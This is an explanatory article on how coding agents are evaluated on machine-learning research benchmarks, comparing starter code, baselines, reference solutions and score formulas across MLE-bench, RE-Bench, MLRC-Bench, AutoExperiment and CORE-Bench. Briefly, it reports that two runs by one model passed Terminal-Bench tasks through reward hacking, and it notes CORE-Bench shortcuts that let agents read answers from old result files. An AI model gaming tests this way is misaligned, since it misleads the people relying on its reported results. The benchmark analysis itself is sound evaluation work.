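# Starter code, baselines and reference solutions in AI research tasks for agents

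## What agents are given in an AI research task

An AI research task for agents is a test in which a language model works on a machine-learning problem without human help. The agent might have to train a small model or make an existing training program run faster. Researchers use these tests to estimate how much of AI development AI systems can do themselves. The agent usually receives a computer with one or more graphics processors, a numerical goal, a time limit and some code.

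Of the materials agents are given, the code varies most from test to test. Some designers supply none, while others supply a working program, ask the agent for a better one, and score the result against that program or a strong human solution. The score then depends heavily on which programs the designers chose.

### The agent, the machine and the number

An agent is a language model running in a loop. A surrounding program, the scaffold, shows the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the output to the record, and the loop starts again. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes its agents this way and gives each one ten hours to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a chosen exam. The scaffold affects the score.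 OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. A training script is a program that builds a network, feeds it data and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions.

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser et al., 2026) has seven tasks that each run on a single GPU. In one, the agent has 40 minutes to train a model on about a million characters of Shakespeare. Its folder contains the data and two programs. `prepare.py` loads the text and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. `train.py` trains a small four-layer network, and the agent writes improved versions of this script without internet access or pretrained models. When the time is up, the test software scores the best model the agent saved,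 using a clean copy of `prepare.py`.

The score in this task is a form of validation loss. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss is high when it assigns low probability to the text that comes next. Validation loss is this loss measured on text held back from training, so memorising the training text does not help. Kampa and colleagues convert it to bits per byte by dividing by the natural logarithm of 2. Guessing evenly among the 65 characters that occur in the text would score about 6.0. The supplied script scores 3.438, and the agent has to score lower.

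Designers can instead fix the loss and measure the time taken to reach it. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), agents must reach a validation loss of 3.28 on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, and faster scripts rank higher.

### Three roles for code

Code can play three roles in these tasks. Starter code is the code in the agent's folder at the start. The baseline is the program designers measure improvement against. The reference solution is a strong program, usually written by people, whose score marks the upper point of the scale.

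In the Shakespeare task, `train.py` is both the starter code and the baseline. No reference solution enters the score, although Kampa and colleagues print published results next to the agents' for context. The designers could instead have handed out a nearly empty file, still measured improvement from `train.py`, and set the top of the scale at a script that an expert had tuned for a week. The starter code, baseline and reference solution would then be three different programs. Or the designers could have handed out the expert's script and asked agents to beat it, so that one program served as all three. An agent that reached the same loss would get a different score in each version, even though the Shakespeare text and the time limit would be the same.

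Real benchmarks use most of these combinations. In the speedrunning benchmark, the script that held the previous record is both the starter code and the baseline, and the script that broke the record is the reference solution. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) separates the starting point from the comparison entirely. In its pre-training task, the agent starts with nanoGPT, a basic codebase for training language models. The benchmark compares the agent's model with one trained using the published OLMo 2 recipe in Megatron-LM, a mature training system that the agent does not receive.

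### The range of starting points

At one end of the range, the agent gets no solution code. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models, and the agent has to write all the code that produces a prediction. *Singularity-Bench* comes next, giving the agent minimal codebases.

Another approach is to remove parts of finished research code. In AutoExperiment, the benchmark introduced in *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025), the agent reads a research paper, fills in the functions missing from the paper's code and runs the experiment. In *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa et al., 2025), the agent instead gets a simple, working method from a research competition and has to develop a better one.

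Software already in commercial use is at the far end of the range. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) requires new GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. These kernels must fit into the libraries that companies use to run models.

| Starting point | Benchmark | What the agent receives | What its result is compared with |
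|---|---|---|---|
| No solution code | MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues | A task description, a dataset and a checker for the submission file | Scores of human competitors |
| Minimal codebase | Singularity-Bench, Zhou and colleagues | A basic program or framework for each task | Mature human-built systems on the same hardware |
| Research repository with parts removed | AutoExperiment, Kim and colleagues | A paper, its code with functions blanked out, and the command that runs the experiment | Results of the original code |
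| Working baseline | MLRC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | A simple method with scripts for training and evaluation | That method and the top human entry |
| Previous record | Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, Zhao and colleagues | The last record's training script, with or without hints | That script and the next record |
| Production library | FastKernels, Oliaro and colleagues | Tasks with the same interfaces as modules in production libraries | The kernels those libraries ship |

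A task's difficulty depends as much on headroom as on the amount of code provided, so the table is not ordered from hard to easy. Headroom is the improvement still available between the starting point and the best achievable solution. A simple teaching script leaves plenty of it, while a kernel that specialists have already tuned may leave very little, even if it comes with a lot of working software.

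Designers use "from scratch" to mean different things. Chan and colleagues say that agents attempt MLE-bench from scratch, meaning that the agents are given no solution to start from. Kampa and colleagues describe most of their own tasks as from scratch even though they give the agent a complete training script, because they mean that the agent may not use a model someone else has trained. By that standard, they mark MLE-bench as not from scratch. Here, a from-scratch task is one in which the agent must write the main components itself.

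### MLE-bench: a task without starter code

In MLE-bench, the agent gets a Kaggle competition's description and data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one A10 GPU to submit a file of predictions. It can check the file's format with a tool that gives no score. Chan and colleagues then compare the predictions with the human leaderboard and award bronze, silver or gold medals under Kaggle's rules. In a competition with a thousand or more teams, a bronze requires a place in the top 10%.

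In MLE-bench, the agent gets a machine with useful Python packages installed, but its folder contains no program that produces a prediction. The MLE-bench paper contrasts this with MLAgentBench, an earlier set of 13 tasks in which the agent received a simple solution to each problem and had to improve on it by at least 10%.

In 2024 many agents failed to produce a valid file. With the best scaffold that Chan and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o1-preview produced one in 82.8% of attempts, GPT-4o in 54.9% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 27.3%. Agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, and they did not always use the checking tool. The best agent, o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions.

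Agents have since surpassed that figure. *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 wins medals in 72.4% of the competitions alone and in 78.2% when taking turns with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results took six hours per competition, a quarter of the original time, on the same type of GPU. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.0% with 48 hours.

Other benchmarks also leave out the solution code. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes one of them, AIRS-Bench, which gives the agent training data, test inputs and 24 hours on an H200 GPU. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues supply "no starter code, training data, or hyperparameter configurations" (hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate).

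### What supplied code does for the agent

Supplied code determines how the parts of the task connect. In MLRC-Bench, a single command runs and evaluates any method. The agent edits one directory, and everything used for scoring is read-only. The agent never has to decide how to load data or format results.

Starter code also spares the agent many set-up failures. Rank and colleagues give a condensed account of one PostTrainBench run in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, at writing Python functions. The agent found a dataset, wrote a training script and started training on about 203,000 examples. Nearly six hours later the job timed out, 38% complete. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time training finished. Then the evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent fetched the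 file, measured a score of 28.7%, trained once more in the last 48 minutes and ended at 37.3%. A supplied script with sensible settings would have saved more than half of the ten hours, but it would also have hidden the agent's ability to recover from these failures.

The agent can also learn from a working program what a reasonable approach looks like and how well it performs. The instructions in the first version of another benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), direct the agent to read the starter files and the baseline's results and to take a snapshot of the original code. Every later modification counts as a change to that snapshot.

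Starter code narrows an agent's search, which usually helps but sometimes does harm. Chen and colleagues argue that agents that keep revising a codebase can get stuck in the wrong region of possible solutions, because they judge each reasonable-looking edit by its score and never work out why the problem is hard. Their system first lists what might be limiting performance, then tests those explanations. On difficult MLE-bench tasks, it reached medal level within five rounds of experiments, while a rival that searches over code tried more than 70 variants without consistently reaching that level. The two systems differ in other ways too, and agents in MLE-bench write their own first draft. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about revising code in general, but doesn't show how much a designer's starter code adds to the problem.

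Starting from faulty code can be worse than starting from none. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests this on ordinary software tasks by giving an agent work that an earlier agent submitted as complete but that still failed the hidden tests. The new agent isn't told about the failure. Compared with a clean start, the success rates of five leading agents fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 20.6 to 34.9 on another. A benchmark's official baseline, unlike some code inherited from a colleague, at least runs correctly.

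### What supplied code removes from the test

A test doesn't measure the agent's ability to do work that the provided code already does. If the folder already contains a four-layer network with an optimizer and a data loader, the agent hasn't shown that it could choose that design or make the parts work together. Making them work together is a separate skill, because a data loader and a network can each be correct on their own while the loader outputs data in a shape the network can't accept.

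The third thing the agent no longer has to do is get a first version running, which is harder than it sounds. Kim and colleagues found that the first attempt usually crashed even when the agent had most of a working repository. Zhou and colleagues go further, arguing that for strong agents, holding most of the system fixed can reduce AI development to tuning the settings of an existing system, and that the larger improvements may lie in the parts the agent isn't allowed to change.

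### Why designers supply code anyway

One good reason to give agents the same starter code is that it makes their runs comparable. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the later version of that benchmark, compares search strategies for research agents. It gives every agent the same baseline from a public codebase, the same list of editable files and the same code editor, so that a difference in score would reflect the strategy. Zhang and colleagues reorganised each competition's code into one standard layout so that file handling would not get in the way of testing new methods.

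Saving compute is another reason to provide starter code. One attempt at every MLE-bench competition takes 1,800 GPU-hours at the original limit of 24 hours each, while one attempt at all seven tasks in *1GC-7RC* takes seven GPU-hours. Small datasets and tight time limits account for much of the difference, but a 40-minute limit would be hard to justify if the agent had to spend most of it writing a data loader. Zou and colleagues require each validation run to finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, so that an agent can make 100 attempts in a few days.

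Supplying code also reduces the number of zero scores, because an agent with a working baseline can always submit it unchanged. A test on which most agents score zero cannot rank them, and it is hard to tell from a zero whether the agent had a poor idea or just failed to produce a file. Zhou and colleagues, who supply as little as they can, accept that restricted tasks isolate particular skills and make failures easier to interpret. This argument for supplying code was strong in 2024, when Llama 3.1 failed to produce a valid file in nearly three quarters of its attempts, but it is weaker now that agents win medals in most of the same competitions.

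### What the score means and whether it carries over

The first question to ask about each benchmark in the table is what its score means. Suppose an agent's program finishes a training job in ten minutes. That is a sixfold speedup over a starter script that takes an hour, but only a 1.2-fold speedup over an expert's script that takes twelve minutes. The agent did the same work in both cases, so readers can infer almost nothing about its ability from a speedup unless they know the baseline.

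The second question is whether skill at improving supplied code carries over to work that begins without any. The rise in MLE-bench scores is some reason for optimism, because the agent writes the first version itself. But its Kaggle problems come with clean data, a clear problem statement and a metric. Chan and colleagues point out that real AI research often includes working out the dataset and the metric.

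## RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench: scoring between a baseline and a reference solution

RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench, two sets of machine-learning research tasks, compare an agent's program with both a baseline and a reference solution, whereas a speedup compares it with only one other program. The baseline scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1, so an agent that scores 0.5 has improved on the baseline half as much as the reference solution does. This common scale lets designers average a task measured in seconds with one measured in accuracy, although they still choose the baseline and the reference solution.

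### Three ways to score the same program

Suppose the task is to make a program run faster. Let B be the baseline's running time, R the reference's and A the agent's. Three measures are in use:

- Speedup = B / A
- Gap closed = (B − A) / (B − R)
- Log gap closed = log(B / A) / log(B / R)

If the baseline takes 100 seconds, the reference takes 50 and an agent's program takes 60, the agent's speedup is 100/60, or 1.67. The agent saves 40 of the 50 seconds that the reference saves, so the gap closed is 0.80. The logarithmic version compares the agent's speedup with the reference's speedup of 2 instead of comparing seconds saved, which gives log(1.67)/log(2), or 0.74.

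Now leave the agent's program and the reference alone and change only the baseline.

| Baseline | Speedup | Gap closed | Log gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 s (tuned) | 1.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 100 s | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 400 s (slowed) | 6.67 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The same 60-second program gets a mediocre score in the first row and an excellent one in the last. A designer who tunes the baseline to 70 seconds has already made the first 30 seconds of savings, which were probably the easiest, while slowing it to 400 seconds gives every agent a large and easy gain.

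A reference solution therefore limits the baseline's influence but doesn't remove it. A slow baseline can inflate a speedup without limit, while a program slower than the reference always scores below 1 on the other two measures. The drawback is that scores bunch together near the top. With the 400-second baseline, a program that takes 100 seconds, twice as long as the reference, still closes 0.86 of the gap. The logarithmic version separates it more from the 60-second program, scoring them 0.67 and 0.91.

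The difference comes from how the two measures score successive improvements. Going from 400 seconds to 50 takes three halvings. On the linear measure, the first halving adds 0.57 to the score, the second 0.29 and the third 0.14, although the last is often the hardest. On the logarithmic measure, each halving adds a third.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) derive the logarithm from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit, so it may use only the ratio x of the new value to the baseline. Credit should also add up, so that a twofold gain followed by a threefold gain earns the same as one sixfold gain. The score f must then satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions that do are multiples of log x. Dividing by the logarithm of the reference solution's ratio gives the reference a score of 1.

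Raw speedup measures how much time the user saves. It suits cases where people actually use the baseline and nobody has a credible expert solution. The logarithmic version is better for running times and other positive quantities with a strong reference solution. Dong and colleagues keep the linear version for measures without a natural zero, such as many Kaggle metrics, where ratios mean little.

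Other benchmarks use similar measures. For example, the speedrunning benchmark's "fraction of speedup recovered" applies the gap-closed measure to training times, and Singularity-Bench uses a related measure called the Singularity-Index.

### MLRC-Bench: seven competitions and their winners

MLRC-Bench scores linearly between the baseline and the reference solution. Zhang and colleagues built it from seven competitions held at machine-learning conferences and workshops between 2022 and 2024. They chose problems that call for a new method and excluded those that a standard algorithm or a long search over settings would solve.

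The baselines are the competitions' sample methods, and the references are the top human entries. In the model-merging task, the baseline averages the models' parameters. Where the original test set was unavailable, Zhang and colleagues made a new one from the development data and, if they could, reran the winning solution on it.

An agent has up to 50 steps and five hours per attempt, or twice that for rainfall prediction. It can test its methods on development data as it goes. The version with the best development score then runs on the hidden test data. Each agent makes eight attempts at a task, and only the best one counts.

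The best agent, running on gemini-exp-1206 (a Google model later renamed Gemini 2.0 Pro), closed 9.3% of the gap on average. The other models in the same scaffold were Llama 3.1 405B (6.3%), GPT-4o (5.4%), o3-mini (4.2%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (−5.2%). The table compares the first and last of these with the winning teams' improvement on the baseline.

| Task | What the method must do | Top human's gain over the baseline | Gap closed, Gemini | Gap closed, Claude |
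|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM merging | Combine specialised language models into one | 68.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | Find the hidden phrases that make a model write malicious code | 621.3% | 12.9% | 39.9% |
| Temporal action localisation | Mark when actions start and end in a video | 284.6% | −0.5% | 0.8% |
| Rainfall prediction | Forecast rain from satellite images | 212.0% | 43.1% | 14.6% |
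| Machine unlearning | Make a model forget part of its training data | 61.9% | 5.6% | −94.7% |
| Next product recommendation | Predict what a shopper will look at next | 412.6% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | Learn to classify images from a few examples | 304.5% | −1.1% | −4.9% |
| Average | | 280.7% | 9.3% | −5.2% |

Rainfall prediction accounts for two thirds of Gemini's total. Without it, the average falls to 3.7%. GPT-4o did even better on that task, closing 47.5% of the gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because similar solutions, variants of a well-known image network called U-Net, are easy to find online. The agents' other good results came on backdoor recovery, where the baseline's guesses are close to random. Both cases are weak evidence that the agents can invent methods.

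Much of the agents' trouble was with ordinary engineering. Gemini's agent fixed only 17.2% of the errors it met when running code, and 11.5% of its steps failed because it gave a tool the wrong arguments. GPT-4o's average fell from 5.4% to 3.5% when it was given ideas from winning teams' reports and recent papers, but rose to 7.1% when it was given ideas from another AI system. OpenAI's o1 rated the ideas behind the agents' programs for innovativeness, and its ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well the programs worked.

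These results are old. Zhang and colleagues kept the 9.3% figure in the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, and in June 2026 a Stanford database's entry for MLRC-Bench still covered only seven agents, the same number the paper tested. Medal rates on MLE-bench have more than quadrupled since o1-preview, so 9.3% is a poor guide to what a current agent would score.

In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a more recent test of the same kind, agents try to improve on published results in 48 tasks taken from research repositories. GPT-5 beat the published result in 9.4% of cases with a standard scaffold and in 33.9% with a better one, and its average normalised improvement rose from 2.6% to 10.3%. The 10.3% isn't comparable with MLRC-Bench's 9.3%, because a published research result is usually much harder to improve on than a competition's sample method.

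### What the average hides

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best or joint-best score on four of MLRC-Bench's seven tasks but finished last overall because of its result in machine unlearning. Its method scored 58.6% below the baseline on that task, and the winning team had beaten the baseline by only 61.9%, the smallest margin of the seven. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of −94.7%. In backdoor recovery, Claude's method beat the baseline by 247.9%, a much larger change, but its score was only 39.9% because the winning team's margin was 621.3%.

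The reference solution therefore implicitly weights each task. When the winning entry is only modestly better than the baseline, the gap between them is small, so a given change in the agent's performance moves its score more than it would if the winning entry were exceptional. Competitions differ in how many strong teams enter and how long they work, so there is no reason to expect the seven winning entries to be equally good.

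Averaging the plain percentage gains instead reverses the ranking, with Claude at 31.9% and Gemini at 25.0%. This is no fairer, since most of Claude's lead comes from a baseline that was barely better than guessing. If we return to gap closed but exclude machine unlearning, the models are almost level, with Claude at 9.7% and Gemini at 9.9%. The evidence doesn't support ranking one model above the other under either formula.

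Designers can limit how much one failure lowers an agent's overall score. Dong and colleagues set every score below the baseline to 0, which would give Claude 9.0% and Gemini 9.5%. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well agents tune the settings of training runs, uses the gap-closed formula but keeps each task's score between −1 and 1 to reduce the influence of tasks with a small gap. The −1 limit wouldn't have helped Claude, whose score of −0.947 is just inside it.

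One reason to keep negative scores is that they show when an agent has replaced a working method with a worse one and failed to notice, since an agent that changes nothing gets 0. In the unlearning task, agents developed their methods on small pictures of everyday objects and animals, but the hidden test used photographs of faces. Claude's best attempt beat the baseline on the development pictures and fell below it on the faces, which Zhang and colleagues class as overfitting. Recording that negative score as 0 would hide the overfitting. Printing the results task by task, as they do, is better than relying on any rule for the average.

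Very small gaps need a different remedy. Dong and colleagues recommend excluding tasks in advance if the reference barely beats the baseline, because such a reference can't define a scale. In another benchmark, SWE-fficiency, they found a task where the expert's program was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. On an unlimited logarithmic scale, that one task would have supplied a third of the total score across several hundred tasks.

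When raw scores vary widely, the linear formula also lets a few tasks dominate the total. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, Dong and colleagues found that the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total with the linear formula and 11% with the logarithm.

### RE-Bench: agents at the upper end of the scale

MLRC-Bench's agents were mostly near 0. On RE-Bench, recent agents are near 1 or above it, and different problems arise.

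In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, each with a starting solution and a human-written reference solution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tasks as several hours of engineering work for a person. In one, the agent has to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Another involves experiments on scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with size and data. Zhang and colleagues, who cite RE-Bench as one source of their formula, count six of the seven tasks as related to language modelling, so the range of topics is narrow.

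Google DeepMind uses five of the tasks and leaves out two that need internet access. Its agent gets 16 attempts of two hours each. Google DeepMind counts the best attempt on four tasks. It uses the average on the scaling-law task, because the agent can't see its own score there and so couldn't pick its best attempt.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports an average score of 1.27 for that model and 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. By this measure, both models do better on average than the human-written solutions.

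The script-speeding task shows how much the formula matters. The starting script took 300 seconds, the human reference 94 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's version 47, which is a 6.4-fold speedup over the starting script. Google describes the result as double the human-normalised baseline score, which fits the plain ratio of 94 to 47. By the formulas above, the gap closed would be 1.23 and the log version 1.60. All four numbers fairly describe the same script, so an average over several tasks depends on which formula the designers picked.

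Linear gap closed is a particularly bad measure for runtimes faster than the reference's. Even a program that finished instantly would save only 300 seconds, compared with the reference's 206, and score 1.46. An agent that cut the time from 47 seconds to 24 would double the speed again but gain only 0.11. Its score on the log version would rise from 1.60 to 2.18.

### Pass marks

Researchers often reduce a score between 0 and 1 to a pass or a fail. Zhang and colleagues count an MLRC-Bench attempt as successful if it closes at least 5% of the gap. They also define eight levels, from no valid output (L1) to better than the top human (L8). L6 covers 5% to 50% of the gap, and no agent got beyond L6 on any task.

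Scoring by a pass mark instead of an average can change the conclusion. GPT-4o's average fell when it received human ideas, mainly because its rainfall score dropped from 47.5% to 12.3%, though both scores are above the 5% pass mark. On machine unlearning, the same ideas raised its score from −18.0% to 6.8%, turning a fail into a pass. Zhang and colleagues accordingly report that human ideas make it more likely that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The pass rate, unlike the average, suggests that agents can use a good idea. It is the better guide to that narrow question, but the 5% mark is so low that a pass may have little practical value.

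METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses a much higher bar on RE-Bench. To estimate how long a task AI systems can complete, it sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on the task, rather than at the reference solution's score. These people could use AI tools, so METR warns that their scores may be too high as a measure of unaided work.

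Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates from METR's published run logs. GPT-4o never passed. GPT-5 passed 38% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%.

Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of the time by METR's standard, yet averaged 1.04 in Google's test. These results are compatible because the tests were scored differently. Google mostly kept the best of 16 attempts, whereas each run in METR's logs passes or fails on its own, and the two organisations used different standards and different sets of tasks. An average can also exceed 1, the reference solution's score, when most of the individual scores don't. For example, an agent that scored 2.0 on one task and 0.8 on four others would average 1.04 despite scoring below the reference on those four.

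### When agents pass the reference

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 97% on the pass/fail version of RE-Bench, so that version has saturated and can no longer separate the strongest models.

Dong and colleagues argue that much benchmark saturation comes from how designers score their tasks, though the usual response is to write harder ones. They tested this on ALE-Bench, where the official contest scores split the top ten models into three statistically distinguishable groups. When the researchers scored each result only by whether the model beat the median human contestant, all ten models fell into a single group, even though nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Giving partial credit up to the human's score, but no extra credit beyond it, didn't separate them either. A log score that could keep rising above the human's level restored the three groups.

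Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score didn't work well either, because a pass mark is informative only about models that score near it. The newest models fell into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task.

A smaller experiment shows how much a passing result can hide. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, and printed the quantity that each test normally compares with a threshold and then discards. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but Opus's median speedup was 10.9, compared with 1.3 for the other two, which was about the same as the reference solution. The printed numbers also revealed two runs by a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that had passed by reward hacking.

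Allowing scores above the reference solution's helps only when agents beat the reference. On MLE-bench, Dong and colleagues' open-ended score separated the top models less well than medal counts did, with about a tenth of the runs in their data beating a gold medal. RE-Bench needs the range above the reference, but MLRC-Bench's early results did not, because no agent came close to a winning entry.

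Designers handle scores above 1 in several ways. AgentHPOBench caps them at 1, which guarantees saturation. Dong and colleagues allow scores up to 3, so that no single task can dominate. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), which tests agents on optimization problems, places the reference at 0.6 when the best possible result is unknown and lets better results approach 1 without reaching it. *MLS-Bench* (2026) sets the best human result on each measure at 50 and keeps 100 for the theoretical limit. Its human average is 42.6 rather than 50 because no single human method is best on every measure.

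Dong and colleagues' rule is the easiest of these to interpret, because a score of 2 on any task means that the agent's speedup is the square of the reference's. The schemes that compress high scores below a ceiling make large differences look small in the range where the leading agents now score.

If agents often beat a reference, it is probably too weak, and designers will want to replace it, which changes every score. Suppose an agent's program takes 40 seconds, the baseline takes 100 and the reference takes 50. The program's log score is 1.32. If the designers switch to a 25-second reference, the score drops to 0.66, although the program hasn't changed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the development of a new AI model, uses a similar scale, replacing the upper reference with stronger models over time, and warns that aggregate scores are comparable only when they share the same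 references. Dong and colleagues recommend fixing the baseline and the reference as of a stated date, and re-running a few old agents whenever the tasks change.

A score above 1 is also easy to over-read. It shows that the agent's best program beat one human-written program, which may be far from the best that people could do with more time. Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench cautiously. Its safety framework defines a level at which a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost, and sets an alert threshold below that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27, which was still under the alert threshold. Google reasons that RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a low score is good evidence that a model can't speed up AI development much. As scores rise past the reference, the benchmark provides less reassurance, but a high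 score still doesn't prove that a model can speed up AI development much.

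## AutoExperiment: removing working code step by step

Kim and colleagues used AutoExperiment to test how much the code an agent is given contributes to its score. They took finished research code, removed more and more of it, and had agents try to get the same results each time. RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench can't measure this effect because each gives the agent a fixed amount of code. Comparing scores across benchmarks doesn't isolate it either, because their problems, time limits and scoring rules also differ.

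### The experiment

Kim and colleagues chose four published papers with working code and identified 85 functions they could remove (33, 23, 15 and 14 per repository). A function is a named block of code that does one job, such as computing a training loss. The agent has to write the n functions that are missing, and it passes if its results fall within 5% of the original results.

Kim and colleagues use "reproduction" for the case where n is zero and the agent would only have to run working code, and "replication" for the case where all the functions are missing and it would have to rebuild the experiment from the paper. They removed at most five functions at a time, which left nine of 14 in the smallest repository, so even the hardest tasks are closer to reproduction than to replication.

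With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o 35.3%. With two missing, they passed 9.6% and 8.5%, and with five missing most models were near zero. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the pass rates are out of date. The steep drop is more interesting because it might reflect how agents depend on supplied code.

The need for debugging helps to explain the failures. First attempts crashed 69.4% of the time, and agents that could read the error and try again did better than "agentless" systems, which put the model through a fixed series of steps.

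Agents also did much better when they had five attempts and only one had to pass. An agent that couldn't write a function would gain nothing from extra attempts, so many of the failures must have been slips. Kim and colleagues see this as a reason to work on verifiers, programs that pick out the correct attempt.

Finally, agents needed the paper's text more as more functions were removed. When a single function is missing, the surrounding code shows its inputs, its outputs and often its purpose. Each further removal takes away some of those clues, so the agent has to get the information from the paper.

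### How much of the fall is compounding?

An agent will pass less often when it has to get two functions right instead of one, even if the second is no harder than the first. If Claude gets each function right 36.5% of the time, and the successes are independent, it gets both right 0.365 × 0.365 = 13.3% of the time.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing, predicted | Two missing, observed | Success per function implied by the observed rate |
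|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 29% |

For both models, compounding accounts for about 23 of the 27 percentage points lost, which leaves about 4 points for everything else.

Those 4 points are weak evidence that the tasks also got harder. Kim and colleagues tested 94 pairs of functions, so Claude was predicted to pass 12 or 13, and it passed 9. Chance alone often produces a shortfall of that size, which is about one standard deviation. The 36.5% is also uncertain because it comes from only 85 tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 47%, and squaring those gives predictions from 7% to 22%. GPT-4o's similar shortfall adds little evidence because it was tested on the same tasks.

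The added difficulty could still be larger than it looks, because the simple prediction is probably too low. Both functions in a pair come from the same paper, and some papers are easier than others. Suppose an agent passes 60% of the single-function tasks in two easy papers and 13% in two hard ones, with the same number of tasks in each paper. Its average is 36.5%, as before, but its predicted pass rate on pairs is now 19%, the average of 0.60² and 0.13². An observed rate of 9.6% would be well below that. Any other shared cause of failure, such as trouble running a particular repository, also raises the prediction. Pass rates for each paper would show how large this effect is.

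Removing a second function should make the task somewhat harder. The two new functions may have to work with each other as well as with the old code, and the agent has fewer examples of the codebase's conventions to copy.

The check also becomes more demanding, with an average of 6.08 test cases when one function is missing and 8.69 when two are. If test cases were independent and equally likely to pass, the extra ones would lower Claude's pass rate from 36.5% to about 24%, which is still far above 9.6%. The extra test cases also aren't a separate cause from compounding, because they are presumably there to check the additional results that the second function affects, and the compounding calculation already counts failures on that function.

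Compounding also explains the scores near zero at n = 5, since 0.365 to the fifth power is 0.6%. Those scores therefore aren't evidence that agents reach a limit on how much missing code they can handle. By the same calculation, scores at n = 5 would rise steeply as agents became more reliable.

| Success per function | Two missing | Five missing | All 33 missing in the largest repository |
|---|---|---|---|
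| 36.5% | 13% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 72% |

An agent that writes each function correctly 95% of the time would score nearly as well with two functions missing as with one, but it would usually fail to rebuild the largest repository. An agent can therefore score well when most of the code is in place and poorly when it starts from scratch, even if no single function is harder to write. The table doesn't account for debugging across functions, which could help the agent, or the loss of surrounding code, which would hurt it.

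### Running supplied code: CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests the n = 0 end of the range. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file but no other instructions for running them. It has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

Agents once often failed to reproduce results even when they had all the code. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35.6% on CORE-Bench Hard, where the code is complete. The same model scored almost exactly the same on AutoExperiment with one function missing. The match may be a coincidence, since the papers and scaffolds differ and only AutoExperiment supplies the run command.

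*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed all 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, and that several other agents missed only one. Results still depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 passed 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex but 51.3% with CORE-Agent, the scaffold Opus used when it passed them all.

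The corrections were necessary partly because supplied code can reveal the answer. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks in CORE-Bench Hard with errors and 20 with shortcuts. Some of the shortcuts let an agent read the requested value from a file of old results without running anything. Weaker agents rarely got far enough to exploit them, so the problem became visible only once scores were high.

CORE-Bench also checked in advance that each paper's code could reproduce its results. A perfect score therefore means that agents can run research code known to work, a standard that much published code doesn't meet.

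### Writing the code from the paper: PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is at the other end of the range. It has agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a leading conference without seeing the authors' code. For each paper, the agent receives the text and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write a complete codebase, including a script that runs all the experiments.

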